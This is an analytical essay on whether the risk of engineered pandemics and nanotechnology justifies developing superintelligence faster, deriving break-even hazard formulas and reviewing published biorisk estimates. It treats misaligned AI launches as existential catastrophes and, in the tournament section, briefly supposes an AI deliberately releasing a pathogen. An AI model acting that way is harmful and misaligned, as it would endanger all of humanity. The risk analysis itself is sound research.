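# Weighing the risks of biotechnology and nanotechnology against the added risk of faster AI development

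## The claim that faster AI would protect against other technologies

Artificial intelligence and biotechnology could both do humanity lasting harm, and some writers add nanotechnology to the list. For more than twenty years, people who study these dangers have disagreed about whether the other technologies are a reason to develop AI faster. Some argue that a very capable and well-behaved AI could protect humanity from engineered diseases and new weapons, so it should be built soon. Others answer that building it in a hurry makes it more likely to cause a disaster of its own. Both claims can be true, so the answer depends on which danger is larger. That comparison requires numerical estimates, most of which are guesses.

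The harm at issue is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Bostrom (2009) defines it in nearly the same way. A plague that killed a large share of humanity would be terrible, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild, because the loss would not be permanent.

An engineered pandemic is caused by a pathogen that someone has deliberately modified or designed, and it may begin with an attack or an accident. Atomically precise manufacturing is a proposed technology for building large products with every atom in a specified place. In older texts it appears as molecular manufacturing, molecular nanotechnology or just nanotechnology.

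Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't meet his definition because it could do only one thing, and the worldwide community of scientists doesn't meet it because it is too loosely connected to count as a single intellect. The case for faster AI development depends more on superintelligence than on AGI, because an AI that merely matched human scientists would add to the labour available to both attackers and defenders.

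### The argument and the premise against it

Bostrom's 2003 paper contains the classic short version of the argument. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Technologies other than AI threaten humanity's survival, and the threat lasts for as long as humanity lacks a strong defence.
2. A well-behaved superintelligence would remove much of that threat.
3. If superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so waiting does not spare humanity the risk of building it.
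4. Each year without superintelligence therefore has a cost, namely another year of exposure to dangers that it would have removed.

*Existential Risk* argues that the threat from new technologies should be taken seriously because humanity has no track record of surviving it. People have survived natural hazards throughout their history, but the dangers they are now creating are new, so past survival is weak grounds for optimism.

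*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) describes two ways a superintelligence could provide this protection, though the essay goes on to argue against the claim. The superintelligence could shut down dangerous biological research, or it could develop countermeasures good enough to stop a deadly infection from spreading. Neither route requires that the dangerous technology never be invented. Bostrom expects the first superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing quickly, so in his view humanity would still get the technology, but with a far more competent system in place to protect against its dangers.

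Bostrom's argument depends on an easily overlooked claim, that someone will build superintelligence eventually. Otherwise, people could avoid the risk from AI by never building it. He assumes they will have to face that risk at some point, so the open question is whether superintelligence arrives before or after nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, humanity may never have to face nanotechnology unprotected. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then superintelligence as well. Bostrom concludes that the way to minimise overall risk is to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

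Those two phrases conflict, because care takes time. This leads to the opposing premise that the sooner superintelligence arrives, the less time people have to learn how to make it safe, and the riskier it is to build. Bostrom's comparison of the two orders is straightforward only if the risk from AI is the same in both. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that bringing superintelligence forward so that it comes first leaves less time for work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and that this loss could cancel or outweigh the benefit. Delaying the dangerous technologies while leaving the date of superintelligence unchanged would also change the order, without reducing the time for alignment work, but it would require a degree of international coordination that may not be achievable.

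Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend it on alignment. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause of at least six months, he thought the idea made little sense, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones to come. If he is right, a year of delay shortly before superintelligence arrives would reduce the risk more than a year of delay long before it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a year or two is far too little. He writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown.

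### Risks that accumulate and risks taken once

The argument for haste and the premise against it concern two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from remaining in some condition, and it grows the longer we stay there. The forum encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. Unless somebody learns to deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition. People run it once, when they make the move, and waiting does not by itself add to it. The distinction appears to come from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

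There is always some reason to end a state risk early, but a step risk does not in itself favor haste or delay. The case for delaying a step depends entirely on whether it becomes safer in the meantime. In the argument for haste, the dangers of other technologies are a state risk that superintelligence would end, and building superintelligence is a step risk.

Biotechnology and nanotechnology don't fit neatly into the division between state risks and step risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* counts natural pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as state risks, but treats synthetic biology and nanotechnology as step risks, hazardous thresholds that humanity crosses when the technology matures. This is partly right, since the danger begins only once the capability exists. But the ability to design a lethal pathogen would remain after a safe first year, and more people might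 acquire it over time. Since someone might use it in any given year, it looks like a state risk that begins when the technology matures.

When deciding when to develop superintelligence, how a threat is classified matters less than when it could occur. Suppose that superintelligence could arrive in either 2030 or 2031, and that some weapon will become possible only in 2060. Choosing 2031 adds no risk from the weapon, because superintelligence would be available to counter it in either case. Only the danger during the extra year counts against waiting. A yearly probability can therefore represent both kinds of threat, as long as it can vary from year to year.

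Treating superintelligence as a single step is also a simplification. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) grants that it may arrive through gradual advances and deployments rather than a single launch, though he expects the basic trade-off to still apply. The simplification also assumes that AI poses no further danger once the step succeeds. This is true more or less by definition if the superintelligence is both well-behaved and strong enough to stop any badly behaved rival.

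### Three decisions about speed

People who argue about whether AI should go "faster" are often answering different questions.

One question is whether to build superintelligence now or never. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what happens if it is never built. If the yearly risk of extinction from other causes always stays above some fixed level, however low, then humanity without superintelligence is certain to die out in the end. Any chance of success is better than none, so people should deploy superintelligence eventually, no matter how dangerous it is. This result depends on the assumption about yearly risk, which may be wrong, since better defences against pathogens or settlements beyond Earth might push that risk towards zero without superintelligence. Even if the assumption holds, the result doesn't show when to deploy superintelligence,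 and it is compatible with a very long wait.

Another question is whether superintelligence should come a year earlier or a year later. The case for haste depends mainly on this question, and the main comparison addresses it because the harm and benefit of waiting are both amounts per year. A person can consistently favour building superintelligence and favour building it later. Amodei, for example, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and argues for slowing down in the same passage.

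The remaining decision is whether to add or remove a little effort, such as by taking a job at an AI company or voting for a rule that slows one stage of development. Almost nobody controls the arrival date directly, so weighing such a choice requires an estimate of how much it would change that date. Lifland's group modelled two measures that Amodei had discussed. If a developer delayed one large training run by six weeks but continued the rest of its research, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, an estimate Lifland suspects is slightly too low. If developers had to wait 14 days before using each new model to help build the next, and kept to the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These figures are medians from a model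 with wide uncertainty.

The conversion changes the size of the effect on total risk but usually not its direction. If a year's delay would lower total risk, a week's delay at the same point would normally lower it too, by much less. An exception arises when the effort also changes how safe the AI is on a given date, as when someone moves from capabilities research to safety research. The change in timing and the change in safety then need to be counted separately.

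### What goes into the sum

A judge of the argument needs five inputs:

- the background hazard, *h*: the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI;
- the AI transition risk, *r*: the probability that building superintelligence at a given date causes an existential catastrophe;
- the safety gain per year, *s*: the number of percentage points by which *r* falls if superintelligence arrives one year later;
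- the protected share, *f*: the fraction of the background hazard that a successful superintelligence would remove;
- the measure of loss: whose interests count, and how much.

None of these quantities is fixed. Amodei thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because what developers and governments do changes *r*. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* challenges the protected share, arguing that AI will speed up science in general and so bring lethal pathogens within reach well before any AI is powerful enough to guard against them.

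To show how the inputs work together, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The disease is unlikely to kill the patient on any given day, but the risk accumulates. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk, but if it succeeds, the patient may live for many more years. A more skilful surgeon may also become available later.

In an invented example, 1,000 such patients have a disease that kills 2 in 100 of them each month. The operation kills 10 in 100 if they have it today and 9 in 100 if they have it in a month, because the surgeon will have had more practice. Patients who survive it are cured. If all of them have the operation today, 100 die. If all of them wait, the disease kills 20 during the month and the operation kills about 88 of the remaining 980, for a total of 108, so they should not wait. The table changes one input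 at a time and counts deaths through the later operation at the end of the month.

| Change to the case | Input | Deaths if all operate today | Deaths if all wait a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 108 |
| The disease kills 0.5 in 100 a month | *h* | 100 | 95 |
| A month's practice cuts the surgical risk by 3 points | *s* | 100 | 89 |
| The operation removes only a quarter of the disease's danger | *f* | 114 | 108 |
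| The operation kills 60 in 100 today, 59 in a month | *r* | 600 | 598 |

Each change is enough to reverse the advice. The last is the least obvious, since the surgeon improves by the same single point as in the original case. Of the 20 patients whom the disease kills during the wait, 12 would have died in surgery anyway, so waiting causes only 8 extra deaths, while the surgeon's extra practice saves about 10 lives. Delay therefore adds little risk when the step itself is very dangerous. This means there is a break-even hazard, a level of *h* at which speeding up AI leaves total existential risk unchanged, which can be found with a little algebra.

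The table leaves out the measure of loss because it counts every death equally and covers only one month. A patient who wanted above all to be at a wedding next week might postpone surgery even in the original case. For superintelligence, the largest disagreement is over whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only those of people who already exist. On that view, each year of delay also means that some people die of old age or illness before superintelligence could have helped them, which is why the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27* list this view as a reason to favour speed. For someone who gives equal weight to all future generations, those deaths are still a loss, but a much smaller one than the permanent loss of humanity's future.

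The choice of measure also depends on who is deciding. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes a government that fears destruction in a nuclear war. Its yearly chance of being destroyed is higher than humanity's chance of extinction, so a government concerned mainly with its own survival would accept a more dangerous superintelligence than is best for humanity. Publishing a new safety technique could then backfire by lowering the transition risk just enough for that government to go ahead while the risk is still too high for everyone else.

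## The hazard level at which faster AI breaks even

In 2021 Damon Binder published a small model of when to launch superintelligence. It gives the now-or-never result and also the level of background hazard at which waiting one more year neither helps nor hurts.

### Surviving until launch, then launching safely

Binder assumes that two things have to go right. Humanity must avoid an existential catastrophe until the day somebody launches superintelligence, and then the launch itself must succeed. Success means that humanity achieves its full potential, and failure means extinction. The only goal is to make success as likely as possible, so the quantity to maximise is a product:

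chance of a good outcome = chance of surviving until launch × chance that the launch succeeds

The second factor is 1 − *r*. Waiting shrinks the first factor and, if safety research is getting anywhere, raises the second.

Suppose the launch could happen today or a year from today. Launching today gives a chance of 1 − *r*. Waiting means surviving the year, with probability 1 − *h*, and then launching at the lower risk *r* − *s*. So waiting is better when

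(1 − *h*)(1 − *r* + *s*) > 1 − *r*

Multiplying out and cancelling 1 − *r* from both sides leaves *s* > *h*(1 − *r* + *s*). The *s* inside the brackets is usually tiny compared with 1 − *r*, and it disappears entirely if the delay is a day instead of a year. Without it, the condition is:

wait while *s* / (1 − *r*) > *h*

Binder derives the equation in continuous time by differentiating the product with respect to the launch date. The equation's left side is the proportional yearly gain in launch success. Bostrom says in almost the same words that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

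The proportional change to compare with *h* is the change in the chance of success, not the change in AI transition risk. If the risk falls from 10% to 9%, it shrinks by a tenth, but the chance of success rises from 90% to 91%, a proportional gain of only about 1.1%.

Since 1 − *r* can't exceed 1, waiting is always better when *s* is larger than *h*, however risky the AI is. But no wait is worthwhile beyond a certain length, because the chance of a good outcome can't exceed the chance of surviving until launch. With a hazard of 0.1% a year and an AI risk of 10% today, waiting more than about 105 years is worse than launching now, even if the eventual launch is perfectly safe. With an AI risk of 50% today, the limit is about 690 years.

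### The working formula

Binder assumes that a successful superintelligence would end all other dangers. Relaxing that assumption requires the protected share, *f*, which his model doesn't contain. The formula below extends his model to include *f*, and he is not responsible for that extension.

If superintelligence removes only the fraction *f* of the background hazard, the remainder, (1 − *f*)*h*, threatens humanity during the extra year whether or not the launch has happened. It can't count against waiting. Only *fh* does, so *fh* replaces *h* in Binder's condition, and solving for *h* gives:

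**break-even *h* = *s* / (*f*(1 − *r*))**

Speeding AI up lowers total existential risk if the true background hazard is above this level and raises it if the hazard is below. The period after the later of the two launch dates doesn't affect the comparison, because the leftover hazard is then the same on both paths.

The safety gain, *s*, is in the numerator because moving faster means giving it up. If a year of work adds twice as much safety, the background hazard has to be twice as high to justify skipping that year. Halving the protected share also doubles the break-even hazard, and if superintelligence would protect against nothing, no background hazard is high enough to justify haste.

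The factor 1 − *r* appears because a background catastrophe can remove only the chance of success that remains after accounting for the risk from AI, just as some of the heart patients in the earlier example who died waiting would have died in surgery anyway. With a safety gain of one percentage point a year and full protection, the break-even hazard is 1.1% a year when *r* is 10%, 2% when *r* is 50% and 10% when *r* is 90%.

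So someone who thinks AI is very dangerous should normally favour speed only if the background danger is much larger. The exception is someone who also thinks another year of research would hardly help. At *r* = 99% and *s* = 0.01 points, the break-even hazard is back down to 1%, because haste adds little risk, though it also brings very little benefit.

The original case of those patients is a quick check. Their surgical risk was 10% and fell by one point a month, so the break-even hazard was 1.1% a month. The disease killed 2% of them a month, so operating at once was right.

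For steps of a whole year, the exact formula is *s* / (*f*(1 − *r*) + *s*), which has an additional *s* in the denominator. The difference matters only when safety improves very fast. With *r* at 50%, full protection and a gain of ten points a year, the exact formula gives 17% and the short one gives 20%.

### The highest AI risk worth accepting

The break-even hazard settles whether to wait one more year. To find out when the waiting should stop, Binder needs to know how *r* will change, and he tries the simplest assumption, that it falls by a constant fraction of itself each year. Call that fraction *k*. The safety gain is then *kr*, which gets smaller as the AI gets safer, because there is less risk left to remove. Setting *kr* / (1 − *r*) equal to *h* and solving for *r* gives:

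highest *r* worth accepting = *h* / (*h* + *k*)

In his example, AI transition risk, *r*, falls by 10% of itself each year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. The break-even value of *r* is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1), or about 1%. People should wait until *r* falls to that level, then launch. From a starting risk of 50%, that would take about 39 years.

The same calculation with other values gives the following ceilings on acceptable AI transition risk.

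| Background hazard (*h*) | Risk falls 2% of itself a year | Risk falls 10% of itself a year | Risk falls 30% of itself a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% a year | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1% a year | 33% | 9.1% | 3.2% |

The ceiling is higher when safety progress is slow, because another year of research that achieves little isn't worth much exposure to other hazards. When progress is fast, people should wait for a much safer system, and the wait will be short. For a protected share below 1, *fh* replaces *h*, so halving that share roughly halves the ceiling, except in the cells where the ceiling is already large.

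Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In the table, such a gamble is rational only if the hazard is near 1% a year or safety research progresses very slowly. Whether engineered pandemics raise the hazard to near 1% is an empirical question, and published estimates vary widely.

### Why a 1% threshold should be 2%

Stephen McAleese made a similar comparison in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, using guesses that he describes as very uncertain. He put the risk from a superintelligence built in 2022 at 50%, because almost no alignment work had been done. He supposed that each year of research would lower that risk by about one percentage point, so alignment would take roughly 50 years to solve. He concluded that AI development should speed up if each extra year without superintelligence added more than about 1% to existential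 risk.

The formula gives 2%. With *s* at one point, *r* at 50% and full protection, the break-even hazard is 0.01 / 0.5.

Suppose 1,000 worlds each face a background hazard of 1.5% a year, which is above McAleese's threshold for hurrying. If they all launch AI now, 500 do well. If they all wait a year, 15 are lost and 51% of the other 985 do well, which makes 502. Waiting is slightly better, contrary to McAleese's rule. At a hazard of 2.5%, 497 do well after the wait, so launching now is better.

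McAleese compared the one point gained directly with the added background risk, which counts some worlds twice. AI would later have destroyed about half of the worlds that a background catastrophe destroys during the year, so 1.5 points of background hazard reduce good outcomes by only about 0.75 points.

His rule is still reliable when it favours delay, because a hazard below *s* always favours waiting. On these numbers, his rule and the formula give different answers only for hazards between 1% and 2%. He was aiming only for the right order of magnitude, and a factor of two doesn't change his conclusion that natural hazards are far too small to justify haste. The difference would matter to someone who thought the yearly hazard was around 1.5%.

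The gap also closes over time. If alignment progressed as he supposed, *r* would be 25% after 25 years and the break-even hazard would be 1.3%. After 40 years it would be 1.1%. With a constant hazard of 1.5%, people should therefore wait about 17 years, until AI risk fell to a third, and then launch. With any hazard below 1%, they should wait the full 50 years for the risk to reach zero.

That last result depends on the straight line, and McAleese himself warns that alignment work might have diminishing returns. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 2% of its current value each year. The first year's gain is still one point, so the advice for this year is the same. But later gains shrink, and with a hazard of 0.1% the best launch comes after about 118 years, at a remaining risk of 4.8%. Any recommended launch date deserves much less trust than the decision about the next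 year, because the date depends on a guess about the shape of the whole curve, while the decision depends only on the present values of *r* and *s*.

### One point in a decade

In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, Denkenberger (2025) posed the same problem over ten years for people who want superintelligence eventually or think it inevitable. He wrote that, with a background risk of 0.1% a year and a 10% risk from developing AI now, delay makes sense only if it can bring the AI risk below 9% within a decade.

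This calculation is subtraction again, since ten years at 0.1% a year adds up to one percentage point. The product rule gives nearly the same answer. Humanity survives the decade with a probability of 99.0%, so waiting is safer if the later launch carries a risk below about 9.1%. The correction is small because *r* is low. If AI risk were 80% today, the subtraction rule would require a fall to 79%, although a fall to 79.8% would be enough.

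In this example, safety progress of only a tenth of a point a year justifies the delay, and most people who think alignment research works at all expect more from it than that. But another participant in the thread, who writes as Arepo, was highly sceptical that forcing AI to slow down would gain much in practice, which amounts to claiming that *s* in the formula is close to zero.

Comparing a launch now with a launch in ten years also leaves out the dates in between. If the whole one-point improvement came in the first two years, the best plan would be to wait two years and launch.

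### When the hazard and the pace of safety work change

The table of ceilings assumes a constant hazard, but the break-even condition holds just as well when *h* varies from year to year.

The hazard may well rise. In the same thread, Denkenberger said he expected nuclear and pandemic risks to increase before superintelligence and probably be solved afterwards. Bostrom thinks that if death rates shift sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, since specialised AI could spread the ability to make new bioweapons or raise the stakes between states enough to start a major war.

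The timing of a delay therefore matters. Suppose *r* is 10%, a year of work removes half a percentage point, and protection is complete. The break-even hazard is then 0.56% a year. If the hazard is 0.1% a year before AI can help design pathogens and 1% a year afterwards, a one-year delay lowers total risk if it comes in the earlier period and raises it if it comes in the later one.

The safety gain could rise at the same time, though. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once AGI-level systems exist, because researchers can then study and test the real system instead of its weaker predecessors. He guesses that the fastest progress would last weeks to months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress. If the gain in the later period were two percentage points a year, the break-even hazard would be 2.2%, and delay would be worthwhile even at a hazard of 1%. The calculation therefore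 has to include both the rising hazard and the rising productivity of safety work.

Uneven progress causes another problem, which Binder mentions in a footnote, because his condition covers only the next small step. Suppose *r* is 20%, the hazard is 0.5% a year, and safety work will lower *r* by a tenth of a point a year for five years and then by five points in the sixth. The break-even hazard in the first year is about 0.13%, so by his condition it is better to launch now, with an 80% chance of success. Waiting five years lowers that chance to 78.5%, but waiting six raises it to 83%. Where people have good reason to expect a breakthrough, they should compare whole schedules and not just the next year.

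### Without a single launch date

Real AI systems get more capable in stages, and each one is in use while its successor is in training. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this gradual development, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Operating the current model is a state risk and moving to a stronger one is a step risk, so during a pause the step risk stops but the state risk continues.

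Gan credits Binder and Bostrom with the resulting condition that a month's pause is worthwhile if the knowledge gained, multiplied by the danger it will reduce, exceeds the danger of waiting that month. That product is the same quantity as *s* / (1 − *r*), written in terms of accumulated hazard.

His numbers are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed for 18 months, and he says they are not estimates. On those figures, a month of safety research at the start removes about three percentage points of risk. Dividing by the remaining 25% chance of success gives a break-even hazard of nearly 12% a month. The hazard from operating the first model is about 0.2% a month, so pausing at the start is easily worthwhile, and no plausible background danger would change that.

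The value of a pause then falls, and it turns negative just before month 16. By then the model in use is dangerous, and little of the climb is left for new knowledge to protect. Pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7 if the developer moves its research computers to safety work, but only until month 14.8 if it uses all its computers to serve customers.

So Binder's trade-off still holds if AI has no single launch date, as Bostrom expected, but it needs a second term alongside *h* for the risk from powerful systems already in use. Each year of delay after that point also adds a year of exposure to them. Leaving out this risk makes late delays look better than they are.

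### When failure isn't extinction

Binder treats every failed launch of a superintelligence as extinction and every successful one as equally good. He leaves out outcomes worse than extinction, but notes that a slightly more complicated model could include them. The condition doesn't change if some attempts never produce a superintelligence and do little harm.

To see how much the all-or-nothing assumption matters, suppose a failed launch leaves humanity with a fraction *u* of the value of a success. The loss from failure is then 1 − *u* instead of 1, so *r* and *s* are both multiplied by 1 − *u*. On McAleese's numbers with full protection, if failure preserves half of the value, the break-even hazard drops from 2% to 0.67%, because there is less reason to wait when failure is less bad. If failure is worse than extinction by half the value of a success, *u* is −0.5 and the break-even hazard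 rises to 6%.

People who give similar probabilities of "AI catastrophe" may mean very different failures, and their estimates can be used the same way in the formula only if "catastrophe" means a near-total loss.

### When somebody else decides

The model has one decision-maker, who wants what is best for humanity and can choose the date. Binder's government that fears for its own survival does not meet the condition of wanting what is best for humanity. The *h* it faces is larger than humanity's, so under the formula it would accept a higher AI risk.

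Suppose a government estimates its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, while humanity's is 0.1%, and that AI risk falls each year by 10% of its current level. According to the table, the government would launch when AI risk reached 9.1%, while humanity would want to wait until it fell to 1%. The government would therefore launch about 22 years earlier than is best for humanity. Humanity's chance of a good outcome is 91% if the government launches then and nearly 97% if it waits.

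Binder's worry that publishing a safety technique could backfire is reasonable, but it doesn't quite follow from his simple model. If the risk is 12% and a new technique cuts it to 8%, the government launches immediately and humanity has a 92% chance of success. Without the technique, the government would have waited a little under three years and launched at a risk of 9.1%, which is worse for everybody. The technique does harm only if those three years would have changed who decides, or what they want, for example because the threat of war receded and the government became as patient as humanity would like. Then the delay could have led to a launch at a risk of 1% and a success rate of about 97%.

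Competition raises the maximum acceptable AI risk far more than fear of war does. If a government considers a rival's victory as bad as its own destruction, the yearly chance that the rival launches first counts toward *h*. If that chance is 20% and safety improves at the same 10% rate, the government should accept an AI risk of up to 67%.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similarly grim result with a formal model of two racers. An AI catastrophe would ruin both, whoever caused it, so the loss cancels when each compares launching with waiting, and the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't hold either back. Both launch earlier than a planner acting for both would. The loss cancels only if each treats the rival's advance as a given. If one side's restraint made the other more likely to hold back too, waiting would reduce the chance of catastrophe,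 and the size of the catastrophe would affect the decision again.

Tan acknowledges that in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. That model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's covers a race already under way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also allows for restraint, because states in its model can regard ruin as worse than losing to a rival. Above a certain level of catastrophic risk, a self-interested state's best response is to pause.

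## Estimating the yearly risk from engineered pandemics

A background risk of about 1% a year could justify launching a fairly dangerous AI. The main published estimates for engineered pandemics are all far lower than that when spread evenly over the years they cover. The highest is about 0.034% a year, and the lowest is about 20,000 times smaller.

The estimates differ so much because humanity has no past existential catastrophes to count. Researchers have instead asked specialists for their best guesses, run forecasting panels, and extrapolated from records of much smaller attacks and accidents.

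### What specialists have guessed

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants at an Oxford conference in July 2008 to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. For an engineered pandemic, the median estimates were 30% for one that kills at least a million people, 10% for one that kills at least a billion, and 2% for one that causes human extinction. The median estimate for extinction by superintelligent AI was 5%.

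The survey was informal, and its authors tell readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, but some respondents may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. The respondents were attending a conference on global catastrophes, so they were probably more worried about them than most of their colleagues.

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He gave 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* quotes the same figure from him for all natural risks together. Existential catastrophe includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so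 these figures should be somewhat higher than estimates of extinction alone.

Ord reviewed the main risks again in *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after the book came out, and called the overall picture for pandemics mixed. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, whereas the fastest previous vaccine had taken ten. Genetic sequencing of waste water may reveal an unknown disease before anyone has symptoms, and better filtration could make indoor air much safer. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and laboratories carried on with risky research much as before. Language models were also making it easier for people with bad intentions to learn the necessary biology. Ord said that none of his numbers had moved far, so 1 in 30 is still roughly his estimate.

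Specialists who guess at the risk of human extinction from an engineered pandemic get no feedback that would show them if their estimate was ten times too high, unlike doctors, who soon find out if they have misjudged the odds of a common complication.

### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to try to improve on one-off guesses. In the tournament, 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years away.

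Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the pandemic forecasts. The figures for AI and for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the discussion below it, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. All are medians, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
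|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 3% | 0.8% |
| An engineered pathogen causes extinction | 1% | 0.01% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The specialists and the superforecasters disagree mostly about whether anyone would survive a catastrophic engineered pandemic. Their median probabilities differ less than fourfold for an engineered pathogen killing a tenth of humanity, but a hundredfold for one causing extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe is crude, but it suggests that the specialists thought about one in three of these catastrophes would end in extinction, while the superforecasters thought about one in eighty would.

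The specialists' 1% rests on very few people. Fourteen biorisk specialists took part, eight of them graduate students, and only seven completed the final survey. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and about 42% of all the tournament's specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. (Effective altruism is a movement in which concern about human extinction is common.)

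The organisers also kept the extinction questions out of the written arguments that were supposed to make the tournament better than a survey. They worried that discussing how a pathogen could kill everyone might give somebody ideas for an attack, so they asked these questions only in separate surveys before and after the tournament, where participants gave a number and no reasons.

The specialists' 1% estimate of extinction risk is hard to reconcile with their other answers. When the organisers asked how many biological attacks would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, the specialists' median answer was zero for attacks by states and zero for attacks by anyone else. The superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks in total, yet their estimate of extinction risk was a hundred times lower than the specialists'. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their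 overall estimates to particular routes to extinction. Alternatively, the specialists may have been thinking of a route that none of the questions covered, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose.

The superforecasters' estimates are also open to doubt, because nobody knows whether skill at predicting next year's events carries over to the end of the century. We won't be able to tell in 2100 either. Astral Codex Ten points out about the AI figures that humanity's survival to that date would be very weak evidence on whether 3% or 0.4% was the better forecast. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument barely changed either side's views.

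The wording of a question may affect estimates even more than who answers it. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on specialists, who mostly had settled views already, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. But even an effect a thousandth as large would change their estimates by a factor of a thousand.

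One of the tournament's findings bears directly on how to use these numbers. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics, so it is risky to take the two figures from different people. Ord and the tournament's specialists both rate AI about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, and the superforecasters rate it 38 times as dangerous. If someone combined Ord's 1 in 30 for pandemics with the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI, pandemics would look about nine times more dangerous than AI, which is a view that neither holds. (None of these AI figures is the transition risk, *r*, because they include the chance that nobody builds superintelligence this century.)

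### Extrapolating from attacks and accidents

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) built two simple models from records of real events, aiming for a less subjective estimate than the 2008 survey's.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's accident model starts with a report for the US government on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. In it, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. That gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe, which puts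 the yearly risk of such a catastrophe at between 0.0000016% and 0.00008%.

The assumed 1 in 10,000 chance that a pandemic leads to extinction, described in the paper as somewhat arbitrary and deliberately conservative, affects the model's answer more than anything else. If it were 1 in 100, the top of the range would be 0.008% a year, not far below the figure that the tournament's specialists imply. The model therefore still depends on a guess about how often pandemics lead to extinction, which isn't much easier to make than a direct guess about extinction.

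The other model uses a power law. In the records of terrorism and war, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by a roughly constant factor. Earlier research put that factor at about three for biological and chemical terrorism, so an attack that kills 1,000 people is about 30 times rarer than one that kills a single person. If the pattern holds for the largest attacks, about 14 in a million attacks would kill more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would eventually lead to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 0.00014% a year. A similar calculation for wars gives 0.00005%.

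This estimate extrapolates far beyond its data. The deadliest biological attack in the data, by Japan in China, caused an estimated 30,000 deaths, and 5 billion is more than 150,000 times as many. A small error in the exponent therefore has a large effect. The estimate uses an exponent of 0.5 for terrorism. With 0.4, the risk would be about nine times higher, and with 0.6 about nine times lower. The pattern also may not hold at all, because an attack that kills billions would need a disease that spreads from person to person, and most small attacks do not use one.

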